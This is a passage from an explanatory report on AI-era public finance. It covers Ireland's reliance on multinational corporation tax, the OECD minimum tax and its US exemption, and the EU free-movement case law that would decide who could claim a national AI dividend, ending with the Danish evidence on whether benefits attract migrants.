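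Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87% of the corporation tax, and the ten largest corporate groups paid 59%. Those ten had about 43,000 jobs in Ireland and paid roughly €450,000 in tax per job. Three American companies (Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Apple) likely paid almost half of the 2025 total, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026). Eli Lilly paid €5.8 billion.

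Revenue kept growing in 2026. In September, the finance department expected receipts to exceed its projection of €35.3 billion by "a wide margin", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026). Receipts reached a record €10.8 billion in November. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) attributed the increase to strong technology earnings and the new minimum tax. Monthly figures can be misleading, though. September receipts jumped to €4.9 billion because multinationals paid early, according to McNally's *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early* (2026).

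### The Apple judgment

Apple once paid far less than Ireland's ordinary 12.5% rate. Two of its Irish subsidiaries held rights to use Apple's intellectual property for sales outside the Americas. In 1991 and 2007 the Irish tax authority accepted that most of their profit belonged to "head offices" that had no staff, no premises and no country of tax residence. Ireland therefore taxed only a small part of the profit, and no other country taxed the rest at the time.

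In 2016 the European Commission decided that this arrangement was illegal state aid, meaning a selective advantage that distorts competition. Apple and Ireland both appealed, and a lower EU court sided with them in 2020. On 10 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that decision and upheld the Commission's. The court accepted that the licence profits belonged to the Irish branches, because the head offices had nobody who could have managed the licences.

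Apple paid Ireland €12.7 billion over the following four months. The Irish government had spent eight years arguing that it was not owed this money, presumably because it valued its reputation with other multinationals more than the money. The judgment applies to special treatment for particular companies, so a country can still charge every company a low rate.

### Saving money that could leave

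Ireland set up two savings funds in 2024. The Future Ireland Fund receives 0.8% of GDP a year to help pay for public spending from 2041, when the population will be older. A smaller fund for infrastructure, climate and nature receives €2 billion a year until 2030, and the government can draw on it in a downturn. At the end of 2025 the first fund held about €12.7 billion and the second about €4.1 billion, according to *Future Ireland Funds*, a report by the NTMA, the state agency that manages them. Their total is about half of one year's corporation tax.

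The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council calculates that the government plans to spend €7 of every €8 it collects in corporation tax from 2027 to 2030 and save the other €1. The council classifies about €20 billion of the 2026 receipts as potentially temporary. Without that money, a forecast surplus of €9 billion would become a deficit of €11 billion. The government will have to borrow for some of its payments into the savings funds, according to the council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026).

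Ireland has never promised anyone a dividend, but public sector wages and hospital budgets are almost as hard to cut, so using the revenue to fund them is much like making the fixed promise in the earlier example. In December 2025 the finance department warned against making permanent commitments based on corporate tax receipts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Offshoring Risks to Corporate Tax Receipts* (2025).

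Ireland is also exposed to AI because, as Cronin points out, its largest technology taxpayers have invested heavily in it and nobody knows whether the profits will match expectations. The Future Ireland Fund is moving 80% of its money into global shares, which will probably include some of these companies. If the companies move their profits out of Ireland, their shares should keep most of their value and the fund will cushion the loss of tax revenue. If AI profits disappoint everywhere, tax receipts and the fund could both fall.

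### How the 15% minimum works

The 2021 agreement came out of talks at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its second part, Pillar Two, applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. A group tests each country separately. The calculation for country B in the AI example goes as follows.

1. The group divides its tax in B by its profit in B. The effective rate is $46.3 million ÷ $370 million, or 12.5%.
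2. That is 2.5 percentage points below the minimum.
3. The group subtracts an allowance for real activity from its profit. The allowance is higher at first but will eventually be 5% of payroll plus 5% of the value of buildings and equipment. If these add up to $100 million in B, the allowance is $5 million.
4. The top-up tax is 2.5% of the remaining $365 million, or $9.1 million.

Country B can collect the $9.1 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect it. If neither does, a backstop lets the other countries where the group operates collect the tax and divide it according to how many of the group's employees and how much of its equipment each country has.

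Suppose B now tries to attract more profit by cutting its tax rate from 12.5% to 5%. Its ordinary tax falls to $18.5 million, but the top-up rises to $36.5 million. The group's total tax falls only from $55.4 million to $55.0 million, so it has almost no reason to move more profit to B. If B has no domestic top-up tax, the cut has moved revenue from B to another government. A low-tax country therefore does best by collecting the 15% itself, much as Madrid did once Spain had a national floor.

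Ireland has applied the 15% rate to large corporate groups since 2024, with the first payments due in mid-2026. It expects an extra €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. The trade publication Finance Dublin reports no sign of a dramatic departure of companies from Ireland, although taxpayer confidentiality would hide a smaller one.

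Governments can still compete for investment because the minimum tax includes an allowance for real activity. The allowance is small for a subsidiary that only owns software, but a data centre with $10 billion of buildings and equipment could earn $500 million a year free of top-up tax. The allowance roughly exempts the normal return on investment, so the top-up falls mainly on rent, the profit above that return. The minimum tax therefore restrains shifting profits on paper much more than moving new investment.

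Governments can also return some of the tax. Suppose a company makes $100 million, pays $15 million in tax and receives a $10 million research credit that the state would pay in cash if the company owed no tax. The rules count such a credit as income and treat the company as paying $15 million on $110 million. It owes a top-up of $1.5 million and keeps $8.5 million of the credit. Speck asks whether the minimum tax will start another round of competition through incentives like these.

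### The American exemption

In June 2025 the US Congress was considering a punitive tax on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair to American companies. Republicans dropped the proposal after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from part of the minimum tax. On 5 January 2026 the 147 countries in the OECD's tax forum approved the details of this exemption, called "side-by-side".

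For accounting years beginning in 2026 or later, other countries can no longer use the parent-country rule or the backstop to collect missing tax from a group with an American parent. This exemption covers the group's profits in the United States and everywhere else. The countries plan to review the arrangement by 2029.

Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups, so Windfall Trust overstates the exemption when it describes Pillar Two as proceeding "without applying to American MNEs" (multinational enterprises). Ireland's three largest taxpayers are all American, and in December 2026 its finance minister still expected billions from the top-up tax.

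How much of the 15% floor is left depends on where an American AI company books its profit.

| Where the profit is | Minimum tax |
|---|---|
| Ireland, or another country with a domestic top-up tax | 15% |
| A zero-tax country without one | About 12.6%, under American law, but averaged across countries |
| The United States | Whatever Congress decides |

The bottom row probably matters most for AI. The federal tax rate is 21%, but it falls to about 14% on qualifying income from foreign customers, and research credits can lower it further. Before the exemption, if a company's effective US rate was below 15%, other countries could eventually have collected the difference. Now they can't, so only American law limits how low the tax on this profit can go.

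In a zero-tax country, the result depends on the company's other foreign profits. If it books $100 million there, the United States charges it $12.6 million. If the country introduced a 14% tax, it would collect $14 million. Because the United States gives credit for 90% of foreign tax, the company would then owe no US tax on that profit. Its total bill would rise by only $1.4 million, so the country has a strong reason to introduce the tax.

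But suppose the company also makes $100 million in a country that taxes it at 28%. The United States adds its foreign profits together, and the credit for that $28 million cancels the American tax on both amounts. The company then pays no tax on the $100 million it makes in the zero-tax country. A new 14% tax there would cost the company the full $14 million, so that country has a reason to keep its rate at zero. Pillar Two's country-by-country test and its backstop were supposed to prevent this.

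The minimum tax therefore still works where governments choose to collect it, but they now face less outside pressure to collect it from American groups. A higher minimum rate for AI companies would have the same gap. Groups with Korean parents, such as Samsung and SK hynix, remain under the full rules, so a new AI company has one more reason to have an American parent.

A later Congress could close some of the gap by itself. In *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, the economist Kimberly Clausing proposes reforms that would bring American corporate tax closer to international efforts.

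### What the customers' countries get

A minimum tax makes companies pay more, but it does little for country C in the example, where the customers live. Pillar One, the first part of the 2021 agreement, would have given such countries a quarter of a group's profit above a 10% margin, divided in proportion to sales. It covered groups with more than €20 billion of revenue.

Under Pillar One, a group with $100 billion of revenue and $40 billion of profit would have had its first $10 billion of profit taxed where it already was. The right to tax a quarter of the other $30 billion, or $7.5 billion, would have moved to the countries where its customers were. A country with 5% of the sales could have taxed $375 million of profit, collecting about $94 million at a 25% rate. Pillar One would have raised nothing from an AI developer that made a loss, however many customers it had.

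The treaty could not take effect without the United States, because it needed ratification by countries holding at least 600 of 999 votes and the United States had 486. Countries missed their 2024 deadline for signing it, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. Countries have since asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. The delay has helped Ireland, which had expected the reforms to reduce its revenue from 2026. Reuters reported that in October 2025 Ireland's finance minister said the loss would not happen in 2026 because one pillar was not going ahead.

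Several countries charge digital services taxes instead. France has taxed large companies' revenue from online advertising and marketplaces at 3% since 2019, and Britain has taxed revenue from search engines, social media and marketplaces at 2% since 2020. These taxes depend on where the users are, so a company can't avoid them by moving a patent.

Taxing revenue is crude, however. A 3% tax takes 7.5% of the profit from a company with a 40% margin, and 60% of the profit from one with a 5% margin. A company that makes a loss still has to pay. In their current form, these taxes would also miss much of the AI industry, since a paid chatbot subscription is not obviously a search engine, a marketplace or advertising.

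The bigger obstacle is American retaliation, because most of the companies that pay these taxes are American. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada in June 2025 over its digital services tax, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In August 2025 he threatened other countries that have such taxes with tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports. Britain kept its tax through its 2025 trade deal with the United States, but the tax raises only about £800 million a year. A country that needs American chips for its data centres could lose far more than that from export restrictions. Ordinary value-added tax is a safer way to tax AI sales because domestic sellers pay it too, although the Trump administration has also complained about it.

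## The European Union: free movement with conditions on welfare

An owner who wants to avoid a tax can usually find a country willing to take them in, but people who want another country's benefits usually can't move there to claim them, because governments choose which foreigners may settle. The European Union is the main exception. Citizens of its 27 member states can move to any of the others, although average incomes and benefits differ a lot between them. Governments can't keep these newcomers out, so they argue about what newcomers may claim. The EU's Court of Justice has been settling these disputes for decades, and its rulings would largely decide who could collect an AI dividend if one member state began paying it.

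### Three months and five years

The main rules come from the European Union's *Directive 2004/38/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) and depend on how long a person stays.

EU citizens with a valid identity card or passport may stay in another member state for up to three months, with or without a job or savings. To stay longer, they must be employed or self-employed, or have comprehensive health insurance and enough money to live on. Students face a lighter money test, and close family can stay with anyone who qualifies. After five years of continuous legal residence, EU law gives them permanent residence, which doesn't depend on work or money.

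A government must consider each person's situation when deciding whether they have enough money, and can't set one fixed sum for everyone. It generally can't demand more than the income below which its own citizens qualify for social assistance. People who came to look for work can stay beyond three months as long as they keep looking and have a genuine chance of finding a job.

Article 24 of the directive gives EU citizens who live in another member state under the directive a right to the same treatment as that state's own citizens, including on benefits, with two exceptions. The state doesn't have to pay them social assistance during their first three months, or for longer if they are still looking for their first job there. It also doesn't have to give them student grants or loans until they have permanent residence. Neither exception applies to workers and their families.

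| Length of stay | What a person needs in order to stay | Who can claim social assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | An identity card or passport | Workers and their families |
| 3 months to 5 years | Work, or enough money and health insurance | Workers and their families, and in practice few others |
| Over 5 years of legal residence | Nothing more | Everyone |

A person who loses a job involuntarily after more than a year of work and registers as a jobseeker keeps the legal status of a worker. After less than a year of work, the status lasts for at least six months.

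### The judgments on people without work

Rudy Grzelczyk, a French student, paid for his first three years at a Belgian university with small jobs and loans. In his final year the authorities granted him Belgium's minimum income, then withdrew it because he was neither Belgian nor a worker. In 2001 the European Court of Justice held that Belgium couldn't refuse him on those grounds, since a Belgian student in the same position would have received the money. It interpreted EU law as allowing for "a certain degree of financial solidarity" with citizens of other member states, especially when their difficulties were temporary. Until then, people had gained welfare rights in another member state mostly by working there.

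The 2004 directive replaced the legislation behind that ruling, and the Court had to decide how much financial support member states still owed each other's citizens. Peter Brey and his wife, two German pensioners, moved to Austria in 2011 with a pension and care allowance of about €1,090 a month. They asked for an Austrian supplement of about €327. Austria refused because it considered their income too low for them to live there legally.

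In 2013 the Court agreed that the supplement was social assistance, which it defined as help for people who can't meet their own basic needs. But it ruled that Austria couldn't refuse it automatically. Officials had to consider the couple's circumstances and the burden on the welfare system as a whole. This test is hard for a government to meet, because €327 a month is never much of a burden on a national budget unless officials can also count the payments to everyone else in the same position.

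A year later the Court changed direction. Elisabeta Dano, a Romanian living in Leipzig with her small son, had never worked in Romania or Germany and wasn't looking for a job. Germany paid her €184 a month in child benefit but refused her its basic income support. In *Elisabeta Dano, Florin Dano v Jobcenter Leipzig* (2014), the Court held that she could demand equal treatment only if she met the directive's conditions for living in Germany, which included having enough money without the benefit she was claiming. She didn't have enough, so Germany could refuse her claim without estimating what it would cost the system.

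Nazifa Alimanovic and her eldest daughter, both Swedish citizens, had a better case because they had worked in Germany, in a series of short jobs totalling less than a year. They kept their worker status for six months afterwards. Germany later stopped their benefits, saying they were now only looking for work. The Court allowed this in 2015. It didn't require Germany to consider the family's circumstances, because the directive's time limits already took account of how long people had worked.

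*Vestische Arbeit Jobcenter Kreis Recklinghausen v Jovanna García-Nieto* (2016) dealt with the first three months of residence. A Spanish woman had found work in a German kitchen, and her partner and his son joined her in late June 2012. Germany refused the partner and son income support for August and September. The Court upheld the refusal, again without requiring an individual assessment. If the couple had been married, he would probably have had a claim as a worker's husband.

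All of these cases were about help for people in need, but *Commission v United Kingdom*, also from 2016, was about child benefit and child tax credit, which many families with ordinary incomes received. Britain paid them only to people with a right to live there. The European Commission objected that these were social security benefits, so Britain could not apply the directive's residence conditions to them. The Court agreed that they were social security benefits but still sided with Britain, because it thought that protecting public finances justified the condition. The ruling means that a government can check whether a newcomer is living in the country legally even when a payment, such as an AI dividend, isn't aimed at the poor.

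Two later cases limited this. In one, a Polish father in Krefeld had lost his job in Germany while his two daughters were at school there. Under separate EU legislation, a worker's children can finish their education in the country, and the parent who looks after them can stay too. In 2020 the Court held that this right didn't depend on having enough money, so Germany couldn't refuse him income support as it could refuse a jobseeker.

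CG, a Croatian and Dutch citizen, had never worked in Northern Ireland. She was living in a refuge with her two small children after leaving a violent partner. Britain had given her a temporary right to stay without checking her finances, but refused her its main income benefit. In 2021 the Court held that she couldn't rely on the directive, because her right to stay came from Britain's more generous national rules, but that officials had to make sure the refusal wouldn't leave her and the children unable to live in dignity. This protects people in immediate danger of destitution, but it would do little for someone who wanted a share of AI profits.

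### Benefits that follow a person abroad

The directive covers what newcomers can claim from their new country. A separate law, *Regulation (EC) No 883/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), sets out which country pays and whether payments continue when someone leaves.

Each country still designs its own benefits. According to *Reforming EU social security coordination* (Pape, 2026), the EU regulation places a person under one country's system at a time, usually where they work or, if they don't work, generally where they live. That country must count earlier periods of insurance, work or residence elsewhere.

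The regulation covers a fixed list of risks, including sickness, old age, unemployment and the cost of raising children. With large exceptions, Article 7 (quoted in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Commission v Slovakia*, 2015) bars governments from cutting or stopping cash benefits because the recipient or the recipient's family lives in another member state.

| Benefit | If the recipient lives in another member state |
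|---|---|
| Old-age pension | Continues without a time limit |
| Sickness benefit in cash | Continues |
| Family benefit | The country of work pays for children abroad, though another country may have to pay first |
| Unemployment benefit | Continues for a limited time while the person looks for work |
| Special non-contributory cash benefit | Stops, and the new country's rules apply |
| Social assistance | Outside the regulation |

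A special non-contributory cash benefit combines features of social security and social assistance, such as a tax-funded top-up for pensioners with very little income. Governments have to list these benefits in an annex to the regulation. A single payment can fall partly into this category, as Britain's disability living allowance did. It had a care part and a mobility part, and a person who moved to another member state could in principle keep the care part. They lost the mobility part because it was a special benefit, as the Upper Tribunal's *KR v SSWP* (2019) explains.

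Austria tested the family benefit rule in 2019, when it began adjusting the amount to prices in the country where the child lived. A Hungarian nurse working in Vienna then received less if her children stayed in Hungary. In 2022 the Court ruled against Austria. The nurse paid the same taxes and contributions as her Austrian colleagues, and Austria didn't vary the benefit with the cost of living inside its own borders. Bavaria, which had a similar rule for its allowance for young children, also lost in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice says Bavarian family allowance infringes EU law*.

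The EU has also just reformed the regulation. The Commission proposed the changes in 2016, and ministers adopted them on 28 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU updates rules on cross-border social security* (2026). Under the old rules, if a woman who lives in France and works in Luxembourg loses her job, France usually pays her unemployment benefit, although Luxembourg collected her contributions. Under the new rules, Luxembourg pays for six months if she has worked there for at least 22 weeks. Pape calls this "a game changer" for Luxembourg, which gets at least three extra years to prepare. If AI destroys many jobs in border regions once the new rules apply, the country that taxed the work will bear more of the immediate cost.

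People without work gained less from the reform. The Commission had wanted the regulation to state that governments may demand legal residence before they pay social security to someone who doesn't work. The final text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves the equal-treatment article unchanged and adds a recital, an explanatory passage, under which governments should respect the rulings from *Brey* to *Commission v United Kingdom*. Under another recital, governments should let people without jobs pay into a health insurance scheme if they can't otherwise get the cover they need to stay. This may help people who have money but can't buy insurance.

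### What kind of benefit an AI dividend would be

No court has ruled on an AI dividend, so its legal position has to be inferred from that of other benefits. Suppose a member state taxes AI profits and pays every resident €5,000 a year, regardless of income or employment.

The payment probably wouldn't count as social assistance. In *Brey*, the Court defined social assistance as support for people who can't meet their own basic needs, and this payment would go to people whatever their income. A 2022 ruling on German child benefit supports this reading. Germany had relied on the exception in Article 24 to refuse the benefit to a Bulgarian mother during her first three months there. The Court held that the exception didn't apply, because Germany paid child benefit under general criteria and didn't assess each family's needs. Germany had to pay her if she had really made her home there.

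The German labour ministry, BMAS, reads the exception more widely, applying it to "any tax-financed social benefits" in *Access to social benefits and exclusion from benefits*. Taken literally, this would include an AI dividend, but it would also include child benefit, to which the Court decided the exception does not apply.

The dividend probably wouldn't be social security either, although this is less obvious. Recipients would have a legal right to the money without any discretionary assessment of their needs, which would meet one condition that the 2026 reform repeats from earlier case law. But the dividend would also have to cover a risk listed in the regulation, and living in a country with profitable AI companies isn't one of them. In 1985 the Court held that Belgium's minimum income wasn't social security because it protected people from poverty in general rather than from a listed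 risk.

Agence Europe's *Court of Justice clarifies conditions for granting social assistance*, reporting on a case about an Albanian woman in Italy, adds a third condition, that employers and employees fund the benefit through contributions. A dividend funded by profit taxes would not meet this condition. But the condition is too strict as a general test, because the regulation expressly includes non-contributory schemes, so the source of the money wouldn't decide whether the dividend qualifies.

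Small changes in design could bring the dividend under the regulation. If parents received a separate payment for each child, it could count as a family benefit, and the state would have to pay it in full for a worker's children living in Romania. A payment only to people over 65 could count as an old-age benefit, and pensioners who moved to Spain would keep it. A government that wants to keep the money in the country would do better to pay every resident the same amount.

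For workers, the classification hardly matters. A separate EU regulation gives them the same "social and tax advantages" as the country's own workers. The Court has long interpreted these to include anything that national workers receive simply because they live in the country, and an AI dividend fits that description well. A Portuguese cleaner in Amsterdam could therefore claim a Dutch dividend from the day she started work.

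A worker might not even have to live in a country to claim its dividend. The EU's Court of Justice has often applied the equal-treatment rule for EU workers to people who work in one member state and live in another. In a small state with 600,000 residents and 200,000 cross-border commuters, a €5,000 dividend for residents would cost €3 billion a year. If commuters could also claim it, the cost would rise to €4 billion, or the payment would have to fall to €3,750. The state could argue that the dividend belongs to its residents, and the Court has sometimes accepted that a commuter's link to the country was too weak. In 2007, it let Germany refuse a child-raising allowance to a woman who lived in the Netherlands and had only a very small job in Germany. A full-time commuter would have a much stronger case.

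### Who could claim after one month, one year and six years

These are the likely results for the universal €5,000 dividend. The newcomer has to be an EU citizen who has really moved to the country, since a tourist could not claim to have made a home there.

| Newcomer's situation | After one month | After one year | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looking for a first job | Probably | Probably, with a real chance of a job | Only with permanent residence, or a real chance of a job |
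| Not working, enough money and health insurance | Probably | Very probably | Yes |
| Not working, too little money | Probably | Generally no | Generally no |

In the bottom row, the poorest newcomer has a better claim in the first month than after a year. Nobody needs money to stay legally for the first three months, and the exception to equal treatment in that period covers only social assistance. At €5,000 a year, those three months would be worth €1,250. After three months, a person without work or enough money has no right to stay under the directive, and so loses the right to equal treatment, as in *Dano*. Even six years in the country wouldn't necessarily help, because only years in which the person met the directive's conditions count towards permanent residence.

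Whether someone has enough money to stay could depend on whether officials count the dividend. Brey was about €327 a month short. A dividend of €5,000 a year is €417 a month, so if officials counted it, he would have had enough to live in Austria legally and could have claimed the dividend. If they didn't, he would have had no right to stay or to claim the dividend. In *Dano* the Court told officials to leave out the benefit a person was claiming, which suggests they wouldn't count the dividend. In other cases, though, the Court has accepted money from almost any source, including a relative. The question would matter much more with a dividend of €20,000 a year, which could be enough to live on.

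A means-tested dividend would look like social assistance, so the state could refuse it to all newcomers except workers and their families during their first three months of residence. It could refuse jobseekers for longer, and most other people without enough money until they had permanent residence. EU law therefore makes a payment to the poor easier to protect from newcomers than a payment to everybody. However, means-testing discourages residents from earning more, because they lose the dividend as their income rises, and officials have to check everyone's income.

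The state couldn't avoid all this by paying only its own citizens, because a citizenship rule would openly discriminate by nationality against EU citizens who live there legally, which the treaties forbid. Calling the money a return on public property probably wouldn't make the rule lawful.

A long waiting period would also be difficult to defend because, even if it applied to everyone, the state's own citizens would find it easier to meet. In 2012 the Court rejected a Dutch rule that made migrant workers live in the Netherlands for three of the previous six years before they could get funding to study abroad. In May 2026 it ruled against an Italian law that required ten years of residence for certain benefits, as Ara's *The European justice declares illegal to prohibit access to social benefits* (2026) reported. The Italian case came under asylum law, so it doesn't directly decide what a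 state can ask of EU citizens, but the Court again objected that newcomers were at a disadvantage.

Britain tried to change this by negotiation, and in February 2016 the other member states agreed to a mechanism that would have let it limit in-work benefits for newly arrived EU workers for up to four years. The agreement lapsed when British voters chose to leave the EU that June. The agreement still suggests that member states could agree on a waiting period for an AI dividend, but that a government probably couldn't impose one on workers by itself.

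Governments have more freedom to restrict benefits for people from outside the EU, although EU law protects some of them too. The Court of Justice of the EU (2026) considered whether Italy could reserve a social assistance allowance for foreigners with a long-term residence permit. It held that the equal-treatment rule an Albanian woman relied on covered only social security for people active in the labour market. Denmark has an opt-out from much of EU immigration law, so it has been able to go further and pay many non-EU newcomers lower benefits.

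### When fewer movers have jobs

These rights depend so heavily on work that a large fall in employment would change who can use them. The effect would be slow for people who had already moved and much faster for new arrivals.

Suppose AI eliminates the jobs of 400 EU citizens working in other member states. Of these, 160 have permanent residence, 160 have worked for more than a year and 80 for less. Those with permanent residence keep all their rights. Those who worked for more than a year legally remain workers as long as they register as jobseekers and stay available for work. The other 80 could lose that status after six months. They could then stay only if they were looking for work with a genuine chance of finding it, or could show that they had enough money to support themselves.

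If 800 of every 1,000 people who want to move would have found work before the jobs disappeared, and only 400 do afterwards, the number who have to rely on the rules for people without jobs triples, from 200 to 600. Those with savings or a pension can still settle. The others can stay for three months, or longer if they can convince officials that they have a real chance of getting a job, which would be hard in an economy that needs few workers.

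The people best able to move would then be those who don't need the dividend. An owner of AI shares can easily pass the money test in any member state. A translator in Bulgaria who has lost her work to AI is also an EU citizen, but she cannot move to the country where the profits are and live on its dividend.

Movers would also be less free than citizens to stop working. A Dutch citizen could stop looking for work and live on a Dutch dividend without affecting her right to stay. A Spanish neighbour who did the same before getting permanent residence would lose her worker status, and with it the dividend, unless she had enough other money. Korinek and Juelfs's argument for letting people choose freely whether to work would therefore hold only for citizens and long-settled foreigners.

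The Court defines work broadly, which makes the conditions on welfare easier to meet. The job has to be real and more than marginal, but it can be part-time and pay too little to live on. In 2010 the Court held that a cleaner who worked five and a half hours a week could count as a worker. If a job like that brought a right to €5,000 a year and to social assistance, people would accept it for very low pay, and some employers would invent jobs. Governments would then have to check whether jobs were genuine, much as Spain's regions have to check whether wealthy people really live in Madrid.

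Governments could change the rules before any of this happened, for example by tying the right to stay to something other than paid work, such as study or caring for relatives. But the recent reform of one regulation took ten years, and changing the directive would raise the same dispute about whose taxpayers support whom. If the Union paid the dividend, as proposals for a "euro-dividend" suggest, that dispute would be about contributions to a common budget, and nobody would gain by moving from one member state to another.

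### How many people move for benefits

In public debate, northern Europeans have often assumed that generous welfare states attract poor people from the rest of the Union. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Welfare Magnet Hypothesis, Fiscal Burden, and Immigration Skill Selectivity* (Razin and Wahba, 2015).

They asked whether generous countries end up with a less skilled mix of migrants. For each pair of countries, they calculated the share of the origin country's highly educated people who had moved to the host country, then subtracted the same share for its less educated people. If 3% of a country's graduates and 2% of its less educated population live in a given host country, the difference is one percentage point. They then examined how this difference varied with the generosity of the host's welfare state, correcting for differences in the quality of schooling.

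The study compares two groups of migrants. Citizens of European countries with free movement can decide whether to move, while people from elsewhere need the host government to admit them. If benefits attract people who expect to gain from them, a generous country should get a less skilled mix of migrants from the free-movement group. It should get a more skilled mix from the restricted group, because voters worried about the cost of benefits should want the government to select skilled migrants, who will pay more in tax.

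Razin and Wahba found both patterns even after allowing for differences in how much each country rewards skill. That adjustment matters because generous welfare states tend to have smaller gaps between high and low wages, which could put graduates off regardless of benefits. The result also fits an equal dividend, because a payment of €5,000 adds half to an income of €10,000 but only a twentieth to an income of €100,000.

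However, the study measures the skill mix of migrants, which gives little information about how many there are. A generous country could have a less skilled mix only because graduates avoid its taxes, even if it gains no extra claimants. The cost of an AI dividend depends on the number of claimants, and their education matters only if they also help fund the scheme. The two groups also differ in more than the border rules they face. Someone who moves to France from Portugal has a shorter journey, a smaller gain in income and more recognisable qualifications than someone who moves there from Senegal.

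Corrado Giulietti and colleagues (2013) studied whether unemployment benefits affected the number of immigrants to 19 European countries from 1993 to 2008. Higher benefit spending went together with somewhat more immigration, but the link largely disappeared when they allowed for immigration's own effect on spending. Newcomers who lose their jobs raise spending, and a government may change its benefits in response to immigration. The result counts against the popular version of the claim, but it doesn't strictly contradict Razin and Wahba's finding, because benefits could change who comes without much changing how many do.

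The 2004 enlargement gives a cruder test. When eight central and eastern European countries joined the EU, only Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets fully from the start. Sweden also gave the newcomers normal access to its welfare state, while Britain and Ireland restricted theirs. Within a few years, hundreds of thousands of people had moved to Britain and Ireland, but only several thousand a year went to Sweden. Plentiful jobs and an English-speaking workforce in Britain and Ireland evidently outweighed Sweden's benefits. Benefits may still have some effect, because Sweden might have attracted even fewer people without them.

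Most EU citizens who could have moved to another member state and claimed benefits without working did not move. In a 2013 study for the European Commission, the consultancies ICF GHK and Milieu estimated that EU citizens living in another member state without working made up at most about 1% of the EU's population. Movers from other member states were less than 1% of the recipients of special non-contributory benefits in six of the countries studied, 1–5% in five more, including Germany and France, and over 5% only in Belgium and Ireland.

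These low figures are partly a result of the restrictions. People who know that Germany will refuse them have little reason to go, so the figures don't show how many would go if they could claim. The benefits were also mostly for people who were old, disabled or very poor. A universal dividend would be open to many more people and much easier to claim.

The dividend would probably influence pensioners' decisions to move more than workers'. A young Bulgarian who takes a job in the Netherlands already gains far more than €5,000 a year in wages, so the dividend would add only a small incentive. A retired couple gain nothing from higher Dutch wages, but they would collect €10,000 a year between them, and if their pensions were just high enough to pass the money test, the Netherlands would probably have to pay them. Higher rents would offset some of that, and many people in their seventies don't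 want to leave their grandchildren for any sum a government is likely to offer. None of the studies above measured how such people would respond, because no member state has yet paid all its residents anything like this amount.

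## Denmark's benefit cuts for newcomers: a test of welfare migration

Denmark cut its benefits for many newcomers in 2002, restored them in 2012 and cut them again in 2015. Economists have used these changes to test the welfare magnet hypothesis, the idea that generous benefits attract migrants, particularly people who expect to have trouble finding work. Two analyses of the same reforms give very different estimates of how many people the benefits attracted. The effects on families who received the lower benefits are clearer, and most of them were bad.

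### Three changes in thirteen years

In 2001 Denmark's social assistance was among the most generous in the world, and net welfare transfers to non-Western immigrants came to 3.4% of public spending. In March 2002 a newly elected government proposed Start Aid, a lower rate of assistance for newcomers, which took effect on 1 July. Migrants from outside the EU received the lower rate for their first seven years, so the policy worked much like a long waiting period for the full benefit. Benefits for Danes and for migrants from the EU did not change. A later government repealed Start Aid in January 2012, and the next government reinstated it in September 2015.

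*The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis* (Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven, 2020) puts the first cut at about 50%. *Refugee Benefit Cuts* (Dustmann, Landersø and Andersen, 2024) puts it at 40% for the average refugee, with larger cuts for couples. According to its companion paper, *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Cuts on Children and Adolescents* (2024), an adult refugee with children could claim about $1,300 a month before the reform and $750 after it. The loss of about $6,600 a year is larger than the $5,000 dividend in the imagined state.

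If migration falls after a single benefit cut, the cause could easily be something else, such as the end of a war. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation if migration falls when benefits are cut, recovers when they are raised again, and falls again after the next cut. But each of Denmark's three benefit changes followed a change of government, and the governments that cut benefits also tightened other immigration rules.

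### An estimate of 5,000 people a year

Agersnap and colleagues first compared non-EU migrants in Denmark with migrants from countries that already belonged to the EU in 2001, who kept their full benefits. They measured each group's yearly net migration relative to the number of migrants already in Denmark and removed the trend from 1980 to 2001. They also used differences in how much Start Aid cut benefits for different types of household. In a second comparison, they compared non-EU migration to Denmark with migration to a weighted mix of other Nordic countries.

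Both methods showed a large effect. Agersnap and colleagues found that the 2002 cut reduced net immigration by about 5,000 people a year and that the repeal reversed the effect almost exactly. They calculated an elasticity of 1.3, which means a 10% cut in benefits reduces yearly net migration by about 13%. Asylum seekers and family migrants accounted for the response.

Their first method used the yearly change in the number of migrants aged 30 and over living in Denmark. That figure can't show how many of the missing 5,000 never came and how many left.

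### A much smaller estimate from the same reforms

Adema (2026), in a comment also titled *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, puts the elasticity at no more than 0.28 for arrivals and 0.14 for the number of non-EU migrants living in Denmark.

Part of the disagreement is about how to calculate the elasticity. Adema objects to using a percentage change in net migration, because the result depends so much on the starting level. Net migration was roughly 7,400 people a year before the cut, so a fall of 5,000 is a 68% drop. Dividing that by the 50% benefit cut gives an elasticity of about 1.35, close to the published figure. If net migration had started at 3,700, the same fall would have given an elasticity of 2.7, even though the cut would have kept away the same number of people.

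The age limit caused another problem. Agersnap and colleagues left out people under 30 because Denmark had also banned most marriage migration by couples in which either partner was under 24. But the number of migrants over 30 also grows when migrants already in Denmark turn 30. Many young people had arrived in the 1990s, so these birthdays raised the figures before 2002 and made the later fall look steeper. When Adema counted arrivals minus departures instead, the average shortfall for 2002 to 2011 dropped from 3,900 people a year to 1,900.

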